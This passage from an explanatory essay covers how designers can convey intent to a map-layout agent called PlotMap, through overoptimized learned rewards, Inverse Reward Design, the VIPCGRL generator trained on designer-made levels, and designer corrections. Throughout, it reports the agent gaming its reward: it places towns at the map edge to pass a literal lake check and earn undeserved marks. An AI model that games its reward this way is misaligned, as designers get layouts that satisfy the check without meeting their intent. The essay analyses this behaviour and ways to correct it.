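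Yang and colleagues reduced the fall to 16.4 points by ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same ones. Applied to PlotMap, this would make edge layouts earn undeserved marks less often, but it wouldn't correct the lake check.

Optimizing a learned reward doesn't always make the results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every output correctly, so choosing the outputs with the highest scores does no harm. The dangerous errors favour behaviour the system can easily adopt. For PlotMap, a preference model that overrated towns at the edge would be worse than one that overrated a rare arrangement, because the agent readily moves places to the edge. Designers would have to keep rating new layouts during training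 to show when training should stop.

### Treating the written rule as evidence

The agent may also learn about the designer's intent from the hand-written lake check, if it doesn't take the check literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a written reward as evidence of what its author wanted. They assume that the author chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the situations the author had in mind. In other situations, it may not reflect the author's wishes.

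*Inverse Reward Design* describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests the reward on a map with no lava, so the reward doesn't properly account for lava. A robot that follows it literally may drive through lava on a new map. With the paper's method, the robot considers all the rewards that would have produced the same behaviour on the original map. Some of them penalise lava heavily, so a cautious robot goes around it. In simulations, this method led to fewer encounters with lava than following the written reward.

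For the lake, a simplified version of the researchers' formula is:

P(rule | intent) ∝ exp(*k* × *V*)

Here *V* is how well the rule's layouts meet the intent on the maps its author had in mind, and *k* reflects how reliably the author chooses good rules. Suppose the author wrote a line rule, which requires only a lake between the towns, but could have written a shore rule, which also requires both towns to be near the water. The agent initially assigns equal probability to two possible intents, line and shore.

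If the author was thinking of a lake with a narrow ring of land around it, every town is near the water anyway. Both rules work equally well for either intent, so the author's choice is not evidence for either one, and the probability of the shore intent stays at 50%.

If the author was thinking of a small lake with plenty of land around it, the choice of rule is more informative. Let *k* be 2, and let *V* be 1 for a rule that works and 0 for one that doesn't. An author with the shore intent would write the line rule about 12% of the time, compared with 50% for an author with the line intent, so the probability of the shore intent falls to about 19%.

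In both cases, the agent should still put the towns on the shore, because that layout satisfies both possible intents and the edge layout satisfies only one. PlotMap's check rates the two layouts equally, but inverse reward design would favor the shore layout if the agent could find the lake.

Someone still has to include the shore reading among the possible intents. *Inverse Reward Design* considers only rewards that are weighted sums of measured features, so one of these features would have to measure nearness to the water. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that the possible intents don't have to take the same form as the rules a designer could write. The program only needs to estimate how likely each intent is.

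The method also depends on knowing which maps the author had in mind. PlotMap's agent went to the edge during training, on the maps its reward was written for. If the program assumed that the author had studied and approved the results on those maps, it would count the edge layouts as evidence for the line intent.

Inverse reward design needs little from designers beyond a written rule and a record of the situations they considered, but it can make an agent too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. A layout agent might likewise avoid putting a town on an island because the designer had never mentioned islands. The researchers simulated the designer in their experiments and left studies with people for later.

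### Learning from levels that designers made

Designers can also show what they want by making examples. In *Human-Aligned Procedural Level Generation Reinforcement Learning via Text-Level-Sketch Shared Representation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,000 small game levels from four designers, each level paired with a written instruction, such as a request for a few large regions. They used the levels to train VIPCGRL, a generator that builds on PCGRL.

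VIPCGRL first learns to convert instructions, levels and sketches into lists of 64 numbers. Items that match in content and style get similar lists, while human-made and AI-made levels get different ones. The agent then edits levels as in PCGRL, but its reward has two parts:

reward = progress towards the instruction + 30 × *λ* × increase in similarity to a human-made level

The human-made level is chosen at random from those with the same instruction, and *λ* sets the weight of the similarity. At the higher of the two weights tested, small tile patterns in the generated levels were much closer to those in human-made levels than an earlier text-controlled generator's were. The levels followed their instructions almost as well as the earlier generator's, scoring 0.84 against 0.87, but were less varied.

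Twenty-six people also rated the levels in half-hour sessions. On a seven-point scale for human-likeness, VIPCGRL scored 4.06, compared with 2.90 for the earlier text-controlled generator and 2.81 for one controlled by numbers. Its levels matched their written instructions better, at 4.25 against 3.41. The improvements are clear, although 4.06 is only about the middle of the scale. Baek and colleagues don't say whether any of the raters were designers.

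The main drawback is the time it takes designers to make the examples. Four designers had to produce an average of 1,250 levels each, which would take more than 20 hours per person even at one minute a level. The same levels can then be used to train many agents.

For PlotMap, designers could place towns on maps by hand, and the agent would earn a reward for similar layouts. If designers usually put towns that are across a lake from each other on its shores, the reward would favour placing them there. But the lists of numbers would have to preserve the relation between the two towns and the lake. Otherwise, a layout could resemble a designer's work overall but have both towns on the same shore.

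A designer could express the constraint more directly by sketching a lake with a dot on either side. VIPCGRL accepts sketches even though its agent trained only on text, and the raters gave the match between sketches and levels 3.68 out of 7. However, a program made these sketches from finished levels, and the researchers acknowledge that these sketches differ from real designers' drawings. They also found that very abstract sketches, which might include a lake with two dots, lost important details.

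### Letting the designer correct the layout

Designers don't have to state every preference in advance if they can easily correct a finished layout. When Wang and colleagues moved Marketown, the trained agent adjusted two other places and left Aquafrost Garrison where it was. After the same edit, CMA-ES also satisfied all the constraints again, but it rearranged the other places so drastically that the new layout had no obvious connection to the old one.

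CMA-ES did this even though its search started from the existing positions. Its score measures only how well the layout satisfies the constraints, regardless of how many towns move. A penalty for distance from the old layout would probably make its changes smaller. The agent moves places in small steps from their current positions, which preserves more of the designer's work. An attempt by the agent takes about five seconds, while a full CMA-ES run takes minutes.

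This comparison is a single example. The agent's low success rates on varied tasks suggest that a designer who moved a town might often have to repair the rest of the layout by hand. The researchers made the edit themselves and did not test the tool with designers.

The agent's adjustments can also look more purposeful than they are. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, Marketown moves south to get across the lake from Veilstead Kingdom, and Aquafrost Garrison moves farther south to stay below Marketown. The researchers call this cooperative behaviour, but a tendency to move places outward could produce the same movement.

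A designer can correct a layout in a moment, and each correction could also serve as a comparison for a preference model. If a designer drags two towns from the edge of the map to the shore, the program can record that the new layout is better than the old one. These comparisons would give the model examples of the agent's actual mistakes, which random layouts rarely provide. But designers also move towns because the story has changed or a label is hard to read, so the program would sometimes have to prompt the designer for the reason.
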